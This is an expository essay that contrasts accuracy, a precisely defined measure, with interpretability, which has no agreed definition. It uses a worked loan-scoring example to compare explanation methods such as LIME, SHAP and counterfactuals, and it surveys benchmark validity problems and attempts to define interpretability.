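# Why interpretability lacks the precise definition that accuracy has, and what this means for explainable AI research

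## What explainable AI produces and what its critics say is missing

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. Some researchers build models simple enough for a person to read. Others write algorithms that give some account of what an unreadable model does. The demand comes largely from the use of learned models by lenders, hospitals and courts in decisions about people. Someone refused a loan, for example, may want to know why. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) says such a person could use an explanation to understand the decision, contest it, or work out what to change before applying again.

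Researchers have a standard measure of how good a model's predictions are, called accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the prediction matches the recorded answer. Interpretability, meaning how far a person can understand a model or its outputs, has no comparable agreed definition. Critics of explainable AI argue that nobody can therefore test claims about interpretability.

### A loan model

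Most of the models in this debate come from supervised learning, in which a program fits a rule to past cases with known answers. Suppose a lender has records of several thousand old loans. Each record gives the borrower's annual income, existing debt and number of late payments over the previous two years, and whether the borrower repaid. Income, debt and late payments are the features, the model's inputs. Whether the borrower repaid is the label, the answer the model should learn to predict. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, its parameters, until its predictions for the old loans come close to the labels. The lender can then use the model to predict the label for a new applicant from the applicant's features. A model that sorts cases into categories, such as "will repay" and "won't repay", is a classifier.

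Say that training ends with this formula, with income and debt in thousands of pounds:

score = 0.45 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt − 0.10 × late payments (counting two at most)

The lender approves anyone who scores 0.50 or more. An applicant with £30,000 in income, £10,000 in debt and three late payments scores 0.45 + 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.35, so the lender refuses the loan.

The formula and the applicant are invented, but real credit scoring is fairly similar. The American company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that FICO gives interpretability as a reason for that choice, and that the features include the debt ratio and the number of late payments.

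Anyone can check the loan formula with a pencil. Anyone can also look at the arithmetic in a neural network of several million parameters, or in a thousand decision trees that vote, but there is far too much of it for a person to follow. This is what researchers usually mean by a black box. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) pointed out early on, in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, that a trained classifier gives the most likely label for a new case, but most methods don't explain why the case got that label. Older AI programs had less of this problem. MYCIN, a 1970s system for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis because people had written them by hand.

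Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also calls a model a black box if it is proprietary. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors to compute its predictions. The loan formula would be a black box in this sense if the lender kept it secret. Publishing a proprietary model ends its secrecy without making it simpler, so the argument about definitions is mostly about models that are too complicated to understand.

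### Reading the model or explaining it afterwards

An interpretable model is one that people are meant to understand directly, such as a short rule list, a small decision tree or a weighted sum of a few features. The loan formula is an example. Designers build such a model by restricting its form before training. They may cap the number of features, or require that the score never rises when late payments increase. The model then serves as its own explanation, which avoids the risk that a separate explanation would describe it inaccurately.

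A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate algorithm, called an explainer, that is applied after training. The explainer takes the trained model as input, often together with one of the model's own inputs. It doesn't change the model, so predictive performance stays the same. Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but that a complex model has to be explained with a simpler approximation.

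Rudin objects that such an explanation is only an approximation. If it matched the black box everywhere, it would be the same function, and the lender could use the explanation instead. So any simpler explanation has to be wrong somewhere. Even where its predictions match, it can misdescribe how the model makes them. For example, a model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal history, without using race. Both features correlate with race in the data Rudin worked with, so an approximation based on race could reproduce most of the model's predictions.

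This seems right about explanations that try to copy a whole model, but it has less force against narrower ones. "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" is a claim about one applicant and one change, and for the invented model it is exactly true. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but concede that large language models have no known interpretable design and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools for them.

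Researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" inconsistently. The glossary in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reserves "interpretable AI" for transparent models and "explainable AI" for a second model, or an importance measure, that explains a black box. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) defines explainability as the ability of a model or its stand-in to give explicit descriptions of what informs a decision, for instance as logical rules, but then uses "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. Reverse-engineering the insides of trained neural networks is usually called "mechanistic interpretability", even though these networks are black boxes.

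People who work with these methods are just as split. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers, seven of whom treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as the same thing. Ten tied explainability to a model's output, and ten tied interpretability to its inner workings. Usage varied more among the academics than among the people in industry. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of work on interpretable models, reports that papers with one word in the title are sometimes about the other, and that even its own authors find the literature hard to follow. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) still finds the terminology inconsistent five years later.

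From here on, "interpretability" means how well a person can understand a model or its outputs, and it covers both approaches. "Explainable AI" refers to the whole field. "Interpretable model" and "post-hoc explanation" keep the meanings given above.

### What the explainers return

Most well-known explainers produce feature attributions, which give each input feature an importance score. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 70.6% had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 techniques for it. Four attribution methods and one method of another kind come up often, and the refused applicant can serve as the example input for all five.

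**LIME** makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. Its output is the short list of weights in that formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to need only the model's outputs. For the loan model, the copies would be made-up applicants similar to the real one. Suppose equal numbers of them have one, two, three, four and five late payments, unrelated to their income and debt, and for simplicity all copies count equally. The fitted formula then takes off 0.02 for each late payment. If the copies have only two to four late payments, it takes off nothing, because late payments after the second don't change the model's output.

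**Gradients** also need only the model and the input. The explainer computes the slope of the output with respect to each feature at that input. The sign shows whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the score, and the size shows how fast. For images, the result is a saliency map, which shows which pixels would change the output most, as in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). The applicant's gradient is +0.01 per £1,000 of income and −0.02 per £1,000 of debt. It is zero for late payments because a small change around three does not change the score.

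**Integrated Gradients** addresses this zero-gradient problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that a plain gradient can be zero where the output is flat, even if the feature changed the output considerably before reaching that point. Their method also uses a baseline input and follows the straight line from it to the actual input. It averages each feature's gradient along the line and multiplies the average by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs.

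A black picture can serve as the baseline for images. A loan application has no obvious equivalent, so this example uses a person with an income of £40,000, a debt of £5,000 and no late payments, who scores 0.75. Along the line from this baseline to the applicant, the slope for late payments is −0.10 for the first two thirds and zero after that. Multiplying the average slope by the applicant's three late payments gives −0.20. Income and debt get −0.10 each, so the total is −0.40, the difference between the baseline score of 0.75 and the applicant's 0.35.

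**SHAP** takes the model, the input and a set of background data. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, and treats the features as the players. The calculation starts from the average prediction over the background data, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. The order can matter when features interact, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions they consider desirable. One is that the starting value and the scores sum exactly to the prediction.

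Suppose the lender's past applicants average £40,000 of income, £5,000 of debt and 0.5 counted late payments, and that these features vary independently. Their average score is 0.70. SHAP then assigns −0.10 to income, −0.10 to debt and −0.15 to late payments. Together, these lower the score from the average of 0.70 to 0.35.

**Counterfactual explanations** provide a changed input rather than importance scores. The changed input would have led the model to a different decision, ideally with as small a change as possible. Wachter and colleagues use a loan as their example and stress that the recipient need not understand the model's internals. A refused applicant has several counterfactuals, and which one makes the smallest change depends on how much income counts as equivalent to one late payment. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of distance measure to the circumstances of the case.

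| Explainer | Further ingredient | Income | Debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | made-up applicants with one to five late payments | +0.01 per £1,000 | −0.02 per £1,000 | −0.02 each |
| Gradient | none | +0.01 per £1,000 | −0.02 per £1,000 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | baseline applicant | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| SHAP | past applicants | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Counterfactual (any one change is enough) | measure of distance | £45,000 instead of £30,000 | £2,500 instead of £10,000 | none instead of three |

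The rows in the table differ because each is the answer to a slightly different question about the same refusal, and the arithmetic is correct in all of them. Income has a positive sign in two rows because more of it would help, and a negative sign in two others because this applicant has less of it than the comparison. Late payments get a zero in one row and the largest score in another. Explainers also often disagree on large models, where nobody can look at the formula to see what is going on.

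### The complaint

Suppose the lender has two candidate classifiers and a test set of 1,000 old loans that neither has seen. One predicts 910 of them correctly and the other 890, so everyone can agree that the first is more accurate on that test set. If the lender then asks which row of the table best explains the refusal, or which classifier is more interpretable, no agreed quantity settles either question. The old records show who repaid, but they contain no correct explanations to compare the rows with. Lipton wrote in 2016 that interpretability "has no formal technical meaning", and ten years later Moshkovitz and colleagues still find no consensus on what counts as an explanation and no formal gold standard for feature attribution. They say that deep learning also advanced faster than its theory, but benchmark results showed that its methods were improving, and XAI has no such signal.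 In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) call research on interpretable models ill-posed because it lacks an agreed and usable definition, and they propose one. Rudin, who has spent years building such models, thinks there can be no all-purpose definition because what makes a model understandable differs between domains. If the critics are right, a researcher can claim that a new method makes models more interpretable without naming any result that would prove the claim wrong.

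## How accuracy is defined and what the definition makes possible

The lender could rank its two classifiers because one got 910 of 1,000 old loans right and the other 890. Anyone who repeats the count will get the same numbers. To rank them this way, the lender needs a prediction for each loan, a recorded answer to compare it with, a rule for scoring the match, and a population that the test loans come from.

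The recorded answer is the label in the lender's files, and the usual scoring rule gives one point if the prediction matches it and none otherwise. The population also matters, though it is easy to forget because it doesn't appear in the count. The lender already knows how the 1,000 old loans turned out and wants to know how often the classifier will be right about future applicants. The old loans help to estimate this only if they resemble the future ones.

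### Estimating risk from a sample

Write D for the population, x for the features of a case, y for its label and h for the classifier. The risk of h is the probability that it errs on a case drawn at random from D. In the notation of Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, slightly simplified:

R(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y)

Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody has the whole population. The lender can compute the share of errors on a sample of m cases, which is the empirical risk:

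R̂(h) = (number of sampled cases with h(x) ≠ y) / m

Accuracy on the sample is 1 − R̂(h). The classifier that got 910 loans right has an empirical risk of 0.09 and an accuracy of 0.91.

Empirical risk on fresh test data is an unbiased estimate of risk, meaning that it is right on average. If each test loan is a random draw from D, the classifier errs on each one with probability R(h). The expected number of errors in m loans is m × R(h), and dividing by m gives R(h). This argument requires that h was fixed before the sample was drawn, and Dziugaite and colleagues note that the equality generally fails when h depends on the sample. For example, a classifier that had memorised its training loans would make no errors on them but might do no better than guessing on a new applicant.

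An estimate that is right on average can still be well off on one particular test set. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how often that happens. For m independent cases and any margin ε,

P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

*Testing for Overfitting* (2023) points out that any two of the confidence level, the sample size and the margin determine the third. For 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2m). With 1,000 test cases, this is √(3.689 / 2,000), or about 0.043, so measured accuracy is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. A margin of one point would require about 18,400 cases.

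This calculation does not depend on what is inside the classifier, so the margin is the same for the loan formula and for a neural network with a billion parameters. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives a bound for neural networks in the same way, by fixing the trained network and treating its errors on held-out cases as independent draws.

The accuracy ranges for the lender's two classifiers, 86.7% to 95.3% and 84.7% to 93.3%, overlap, so they don't show which classifier will do better on future applicants. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, though, because it allows for the worst possible spread of errors. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) also uses a bound that takes the observed spread into account. If the lender only wants an upper limit on risk, the Hoeffding margin at 95% confidence is 3.9 points, while the other bound gives 2.4 points with 90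 errors in 1,000.

The lender could also compare the two classifiers only on the loans where they disagree. Suppose the more accurate one is right on 30 of these loans and the other on 10. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would come up about once in 450 tries. A split of 110 to 90 has the same 20-loan difference, but one at least that uneven would come up about once in six tries.

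All of this requires independent, fresh test cases, and researchers often break both conditions. If someone tests 1,000 classifiers that guess by coin flip on the same 1,000 loans, the best of them will probably score about 55% by luck. The problem gets worse when researchers adjust their models after seeing the test results. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warn that reusing a test set this way easily leads to overfitting to it, and they propose a safe way to reuse it.

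Independence is a problem in cross-validation, which researchers use when they have few cases. They split the data into, say, ten parts, then train ten times, each time leaving out a different part for testing. The training sets overlap heavily, so Gorriz objects to treating the ten results as ten independent experiments.

### What follows from the definition

Accuracy depends only on predictions and correct answers, so any two classifiers that predict the same set of labels can be scored on one scale. Researchers can compare a short rule list with a thousand decision trees without first agreeing on what a good model looks like. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), AI researchers have worked this way since the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, adopted what is now called the Common Task Framework. Everyone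 trains on one part of a dataset and reports predictive accuracy on another. Most benchmarks, the shared test sets that grew out of this framework, are public, so an outsider can rerun a model and check its reported accuracy.

A defined target also lets a computer search for models that do well on it, but counting errors is an awkward way to guide the search. Suppose a borrower repaid, and the model gave repayment a probability of 0.40. Raising that to 0.49 is an improvement, but the model still predicts "won't repay", so the error count stays the same and doesn't indicate how to adjust the model.

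Training therefore usually minimises a substitute loss that changes smoothly. Logistic regression, the method FICO uses, gives each case a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the recorded answer. The loss falls from 0.92 at p = 0.40 to 0.71 at p = 0.49 and 0.51 at p = 0.60. A low average loss also limits the error rate. With two labels, a wrong prediction means that p was at most 0.5, so each error has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The error rate can't be more than the average loss divided by 0.69, so an average loss of 0.1 guarantees an error rate below 15%.

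Theorists can also prove things about classifiers before anyone has tested them. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For weighted sums of three features with a cut-off, like the loan formula, it is four. Write d for this dimension. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between training error and risk, for every classifier in the class at once, is at most a constant times

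√((d + ln(1/δ)) / m)

Dziugaite and colleagues use this result to show that a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest training errors will, given enough data, perform almost as well as the best classifier in its class. They also split risk into approximation and estimation error, which matters for the argument about whether using simple models reduces accuracy. For large neural networks the bound is usually too loose to be useful, and people rely on held-out data instead.

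### Bad inputs

A bank screens a million card payments, of which ten are fraudulent. Its system flags 1,000 payments, including all ten frauds. The other 990 flags are false alarms, but they are its only errors in a million payments, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A system that never flagged anything would catch no fraud but have a higher accuracy, 99.999%, because it would make only ten errors.

This problem, known as the accuracy paradox, arises whenever one label is much more common than the other. The standard remedy is to report other measures too. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, here 1%. Recall is the share of frauds that the system flags, here 100%, compared with zero for the system that flags nothing. Both measures use the same predictions and recorded answers as accuracy and differ only in the scoring rule.

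Even with balanced labels, accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose a default costs the lender £5,000, and refusing someone who would have repaid costs £500 in lost interest. The classifier with 90 errors approves 60 people who default and refuses 30 who would have repaid, which costs the lender £315,000. The one with 110 errors is less accurate but costs only £190,000, because it approves 30 people who default and refuses 80 who would have repaid.

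This is easy to handle mathematically. Gorriz defines risk for any loss between 0 and 1, so the lender can divide its costs by £5,000 and still use Hoeffding's inequality. But somebody has to choose the costs, and a refused applicant who loses a house purchase would probably put the damage above £500.

The recorded answers can also be wrong. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents, which has 400,000 pages in 16 categories. They found wrong labels on about 10.5% of the pages, ranging from 1.5% of résumés to 31.3% of letters. Most of the letters they moved to another category were memos. The most accurate published model scores 98.8% on this benchmark, so it disagrees with the labels on 1.2% of the test pages. If 10.5% of the test labels are also wrong, the model must repeat the wrong label on at least 9.3% of the test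 pages, and its accuracy against correct labels is at most 90.7%.

Part of the explanation is probably that 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. Another part may be the identification codes that lawyers stamped on most pages during litigation against tobacco companies. A classifier that saw only features of these codes reached 69% accuracy, where guessing would give about 6%. When Larson and Leach removed the codes, a leading model's accuracy fell by 11 points. But defects in the data can also lower accuracy. After Larson and Leach fixed all the defects and retrained 13 models, all 13 were more accurate than in the original condition, by 0.9 to 2.9 points.

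Attempts to make a benchmark harder can make its labels worse. If researchers collect the images that models get wrong, they also collect mislabeled images, because a correct prediction on a mislabeled image counts as an error. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 41% of the labels are wrong in one part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images. Label errors also spread, because new benchmarks often copy labels from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) introduces a method for finding these errors by flagging questions that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or subjective answer, compared with 3% of the rest.

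The margin of 4.3 points is guaranteed only for the population that the test cases came from. The pages in the document benchmark all date from before 2006 and concern a single industry. On documents from other sources, models that use only the page image lost up to 28 points, while models that read the text lost three or four. Lenders have a version of this problem that more data of the same kind won't fix. Their records show repayment only for people who got a loan, so a test set made from those records can't measure how accurate a classifier is on applicants the lender used to refuse.

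### Whether a score measures the ability it names

Predicting repayment is a fairly concrete task. Language-model benchmarks are often meant to measure something broader, such as reasoning or safety, and it is much less obvious that their questions do so. Psychologists have long had the same worry about personality tests. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure.

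In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 78.2% defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The low use of statistics has little to do with missing theory, since Hoeffding's inequality has been available for over sixty years.

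One of their examples is GSM8K, a set of maths problems that they consider a generally valid test of grade-school maths. They are less comfortable with treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models do noticeably worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because some models had seen the originals in training.

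Coding benchmarks have had similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified scores models' fixes for 500 real software bugs by running tests, which take the place of a recorded answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct fixes or checked for things that weren't in the problem description. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory.

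OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Models surely became better at programming over this period, but the pass rate alone can't show by how much.

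Statistical checks of validity can disagree. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. A single underlying dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. Those four benchmarks did not form a separate group under a rule Zhu had fixed in advance, which suggests that they measure the same general ability as the others. In a second test, Zhu predicted each benchmark's scores from the other eleven. The best-performing methods predicted more accurately with several dimensions than with one, so a single general score left out useful information. Zhu concludes that researchers should run both tests and say which one a claim of validity rests on.

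The contrast between accuracy and interpretability is somewhat weaker when the target being measured is itself contested. Bean and colleagues give the example of "harmlessness", a word people constantly use to mean different things, much as they do with "interpretability". But researchers who disagree about harmlessness can still agree that a model gave the listed answer to 820 of 1,000 questions. Accuracy is precise once someone has fixed the predictions, the recorded answers, the scoring rule and the population. The definition doesn't determine whether those choices suit the purpose.

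## Why interpretability has no matching definition

To measure the interpretability of its two classifiers the way it measured their accuracy, a lender would again have to specify what to score, the right answers, a scoring rule and a population, but it would get stuck on each one.

### The four gaps

Accuracy is a score for predictions, but it's unclear what an interpretability score would apply to. The lender might want to know whether a person can understand the whole classifier, a single refusal, or the training algorithm. If the classifier is a huge decision tree, a loan officer could follow a single refusal, which takes only a handful of comparisons, without understanding the rest of the tree.

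Different fields also define interpretability differently. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), a model's interpretability depends on whether outsiders can query it, whether its code and parameters are public, and whether anyone has documented its training. By this standard, the loan formula becomes less interpretable if the lender keeps it secret. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025), industry experts list constraints, and a model is interpretable only if it meets all of them. Under this definition, secrecy affects interpretability only if the experts include a constraint on it.

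The lender's files contain no correct explanations, and it is hard to say what one would look like. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) points out that infinitely many explanations fit any given decision, just as infinitely many functions fit a single data point. Only one of them matches what the system did. That explanation could in principle serve as the recorded answer, but for a neural network it would list every weight and every intermediate result, which is accurate but too long to be useful. Any explanation short enough to help leaves out nearly all of this, and there is no agreed rule for what to leave out.

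Researchers could instead ask people to write explanations and treat those as the right answers. Lipton describes a system in which one model learns a strategy and a second model learns to describe it in words by imitating human players' explanations. The second model can score well by matching the players' explanations, even if they don't describe what the first model does.

The scoring rule is a problem because an explanation that helps one reader may be useless to another. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) give the example of a diagnosis, which medical staff may want explained through test results and a patient through symptoms. The purpose of an explanation can even affect whether it has to be true. When a service robot surprises its user, Sheh and Monteath think it may be better to give any plausible explanation the user will accept, as long as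 it fits the behaviour the user is likely to see. For forensic work on a self-driving car, for example, they want the real reason, so a plausible but false explanation would fail.

The remaining problem is defining the population. Suppose 30 data scientists study an explainer's output, and 24 of them then correctly predict what the loan model will do with a new applicant. To generalize from this 80%, a researcher would have to decide which people the claim covers and what questions they would ask. Nobody has a register of users and their questions to sample from. Even with such a register, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of about 25 percentage points for a sample of 30 people.

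### What people want from interpretability

Lipton noticed in 2016 that papers often called models interpretable without defining the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the word was ill-defined and claims about it were "quasi-scientific". The literature suggested the latter, since he found five different aims behind the demand for interpretability.

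One goal of interpretability is trust, which is itself ambiguous. If trust just means confidence that a model performs well, an accuracy score should be enough. It may instead mean feeling at ease with a model, or being willing to hand control to it. Then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. If it errs only where people would err too, they lose nothing by handing over control. If it fails on cases people find easy, someone should keep supervising it, even if its accuracy is just as high.

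Researchers also hope to use readable models to find possible causes. For example, a simple regression might link smoking to lung cancer. But supervised learning finds only associations, so it can at most provide causal hypotheses for scientists to test.

Transferability is whether a model will keep working when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might stop giving asthma patients the treatment that had lowered their death rate. Accuracy on held-out patients would not reveal the problem, since those with asthma had also been treated aggressively. But a doctor who saw "asthma lowers risk" in a short rule list would probably object.

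When a model only advises the person making a decision, the aim is informativeness. A diagnostic model can be informative by showing a doctor similar past cases, even if the doctor learns nothing about how the model works.

The last aim is fair and ethical decision-making. Courts use predictions of reoffending, and high accuracy gives little assurance that these predictions don't discriminate by race. Lipton adds that if people have a right to contest automated decisions, explanations must be falsifiable, and there must be a way to change a decision when its explanation is shown to be false.

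These aims have little in common except that a test score doesn't cover them, and Lipton bases his diagnosis on this gap. Accuracy and most other common metrics need only predictions and correct answers. When people also ask for an interpretation, this suggests that the formal objective has left out something they care about. For example, an employer may want hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but has no formula for ethics. In his 2018 revision, Lipton adds that if such goals were easy to write as functions, people might put them in the objective and consider the problem solved.

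If this is right, it explains why a single definition is hard to find. The pneumonia model's objective left out the effect of treatment, while a reoffending model's objective leaves out fairness, and a definition that captured one would miss the other. Some demands for interpretability should also disappear once someone formalises the missing part. For example, a lender that distrusts accuracy because defaults cost more than lost interest may only need a different loss function.

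The diagnosis applies less well to the refused loan applicant, who may have no complaint about what the lender optimised but still want to know why they were refused. Even a perfect objective would leave that question unanswered.

### What people call interpretable

Lipton also sorted the properties that are supposed to make a model interpretable. Some of them are forms of transparency, which is about how the model works:

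- **Simulatability** concerns the whole model. A person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability** concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns training. For linear models, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet. Deep learning offers no such guarantee.

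The loan formula is simulatable because anyone can do the sum. If the lender renamed the features A, B and C, the formula would still be simulatable, but it would no longer be decomposable, because nobody could say what "−0.10 × C" meant.

Lipton's other category is post-hoc interpretation, which includes verbal explanations, saliency maps and past cases similar to the one being explained. These can give people useful information about a model without showing how it works.

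A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, and so can a person. Human decision-makers are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but nobody can step through the calculations in the officer's brain, so humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. The process that produces their reasons may also be separate from the one that produced the decision. Lipton notes that in hiring and college admissions, praise for "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

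Lipton argues that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, although trees have a reputation for being interpretable and networks for being opaque. A tree in which every path consists of 20 yes-or-no questions has 2^20 endpoints, about a million, which is too many for anyone to read. A network with three inputs, four hidden units and one output has only 21 parameters, which a person can easily read in full. But a prediction from the tree takes only 20 comparisons, while the network needs 16 multiplications, some additions and several evaluations of a non-linear function. Which model is easier to simulate depends on whether that means taking in the whole model or working out one prediction, and Lipton accepts both readings. The tree is probably more decomposable, because a question about blood pressure has an obvious meaning and a hidden unit usually doesn't.

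Linear models are not always more interpretable than deep networks. They often need heavily engineered features to match a network's accuracy, and these features mean little to a reader, whereas the network can work on nearly raw data. Even the weight of a meaningful feature can mislead. People at high risk of flu may be more likely to get vaccinated, so a model without features for old age or weak immunity can give vaccination a weight that makes it look harmful. Adding those features can reverse the weight's sign.

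Lipton advises anyone who claims interpretability to first say which kind they mean. A researcher can show directly that a model has a form of transparency. For post-hoc explanations, the researcher should state an objective and provide evidence that the explanations achieve it.

### How standards bodies and practitioners use the words

In their joint guidelines on testing AI systems, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2020) define accuracy as the proportion of a classifier's predictions that were correct. They define interpretability as the "level of understanding how the underlying (AI) technology works", and explainability as the level of understanding how a system arrived at a given result. The definitions of interpretability and explainability don't include a scale for the level or specify whose understanding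 counts.

ISO/IEC (2022) then published a specification on measuring classification performance. The specification on explainability followed in September 2025 and is mainly a taxonomy of aims and methods. In it, ISO/IEC (2025) concede that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency". They now define explainability as a property of a system that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. Anyone who applies this definition has to specify the audience, and the document discusses ten kinds of stakeholder, including developers, auditors and people affected by a decision.

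In a draft of the same specification, ISO/IEC call a model intrinsically interpretable if it holds its decision process "in an intelligible way", which replaces one undefined word with another. In a note, they add that millions of parameters are not usually intelligible. Their definition of simulatability is more useful because a researcher could test whether people can apply the given criteria in their heads and obtain the output.

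Research papers also contain circular definitions. Sokol and Flach list 17 terms in common use, from "explicability" to "sensemaking", and quote definitions such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it". Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, tabulated the definitions in 16 papers. In some, "transparent" meant that a person could understand each component, and in others it was a synonym for "interpretable". Graziani and colleagues invited 18 experts from technical and social disciplines to help settle the terminology, but the paper's definition of interpretability ends with "making the overall process understandable by a human", which is as hard to measure as the earlier definitions.

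Interviews by Dhaini and colleagues give some idea of how this affects people who use explainers at work. Between December 2023 and September 2024, they interviewed 15 specialists in software that processes language, all of whom used explainers of the same broad type as LIME and SHAP. Eleven said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals.

Those goals varied. Dhaini and colleagues classed nine interviewees' reasons purely as justification, such as winning users' trust or complying with regulations. Two interviewees wanted only control, for instance to debug a model, and the other four had mixed motives. When asked what makes an explanation useful, interviewees often said that it should reflect what the model does and be easy to understand. These requirements can conflict, as they do in the printout of a network's weights.

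Interviewees also complained about ambiguous terms, the lack of agreed metrics and benchmarks, and the shortage of human-written explanations to check results against. Some in industry were unsure what the EU's AI Act required of them. Other complaints were about slow methods and badly maintained software, which a better definition wouldn't fix. And 15 people can't represent a profession, especially as only 14 of the 94 experts the researchers contacted were interested in taking part, and the fifteenth came through a referral. Still, the complaints about metrics and the shortage of human-written explanations are close to what one would expect if the critics are right.

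### Whether someone could still find a definition

Many exact concepts started out vague, so the present confusion about interpretability doesn't prove that it can't be defined. But the philosophical book *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) treats the question of what interpretability is as more fundamental than the technical difficulty of extracting explanations.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact and more useful one. For example, temperature replaced the everyday idea of warmth. The new concept need not match the old one everywhere. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, and physicists didn't redefine temperature to match the feeling. An explication is therefore more or less suitable for its purpose, rather than true or false.

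*An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) applies Carnap's main criteria of similarity to the old concept, exactness and fruitfulness. Accuracy does well on all three. It is close to one ordinary meaning of "good at predicting", it is exact, and theorists have proved a lot about it. For interpretability, exactness alone is easy to achieve. For example, the number of features in a model is an exact measure, but the loan formula with features A, B and C has as few features as the original and is much harder to understand.

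Nobody can prove that a precise definition captures a vague concept, but Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, describe two kinds of argument that come close. One is convergence. In the 1930s, logicians proposed several definitions of a computable function that turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence that they captured the same idea. Feature attribution methods have not converged. They all address which features are important to a prediction but give very different answers, so Bordt and colleagues conclude that they can't all be formalising the same idea.

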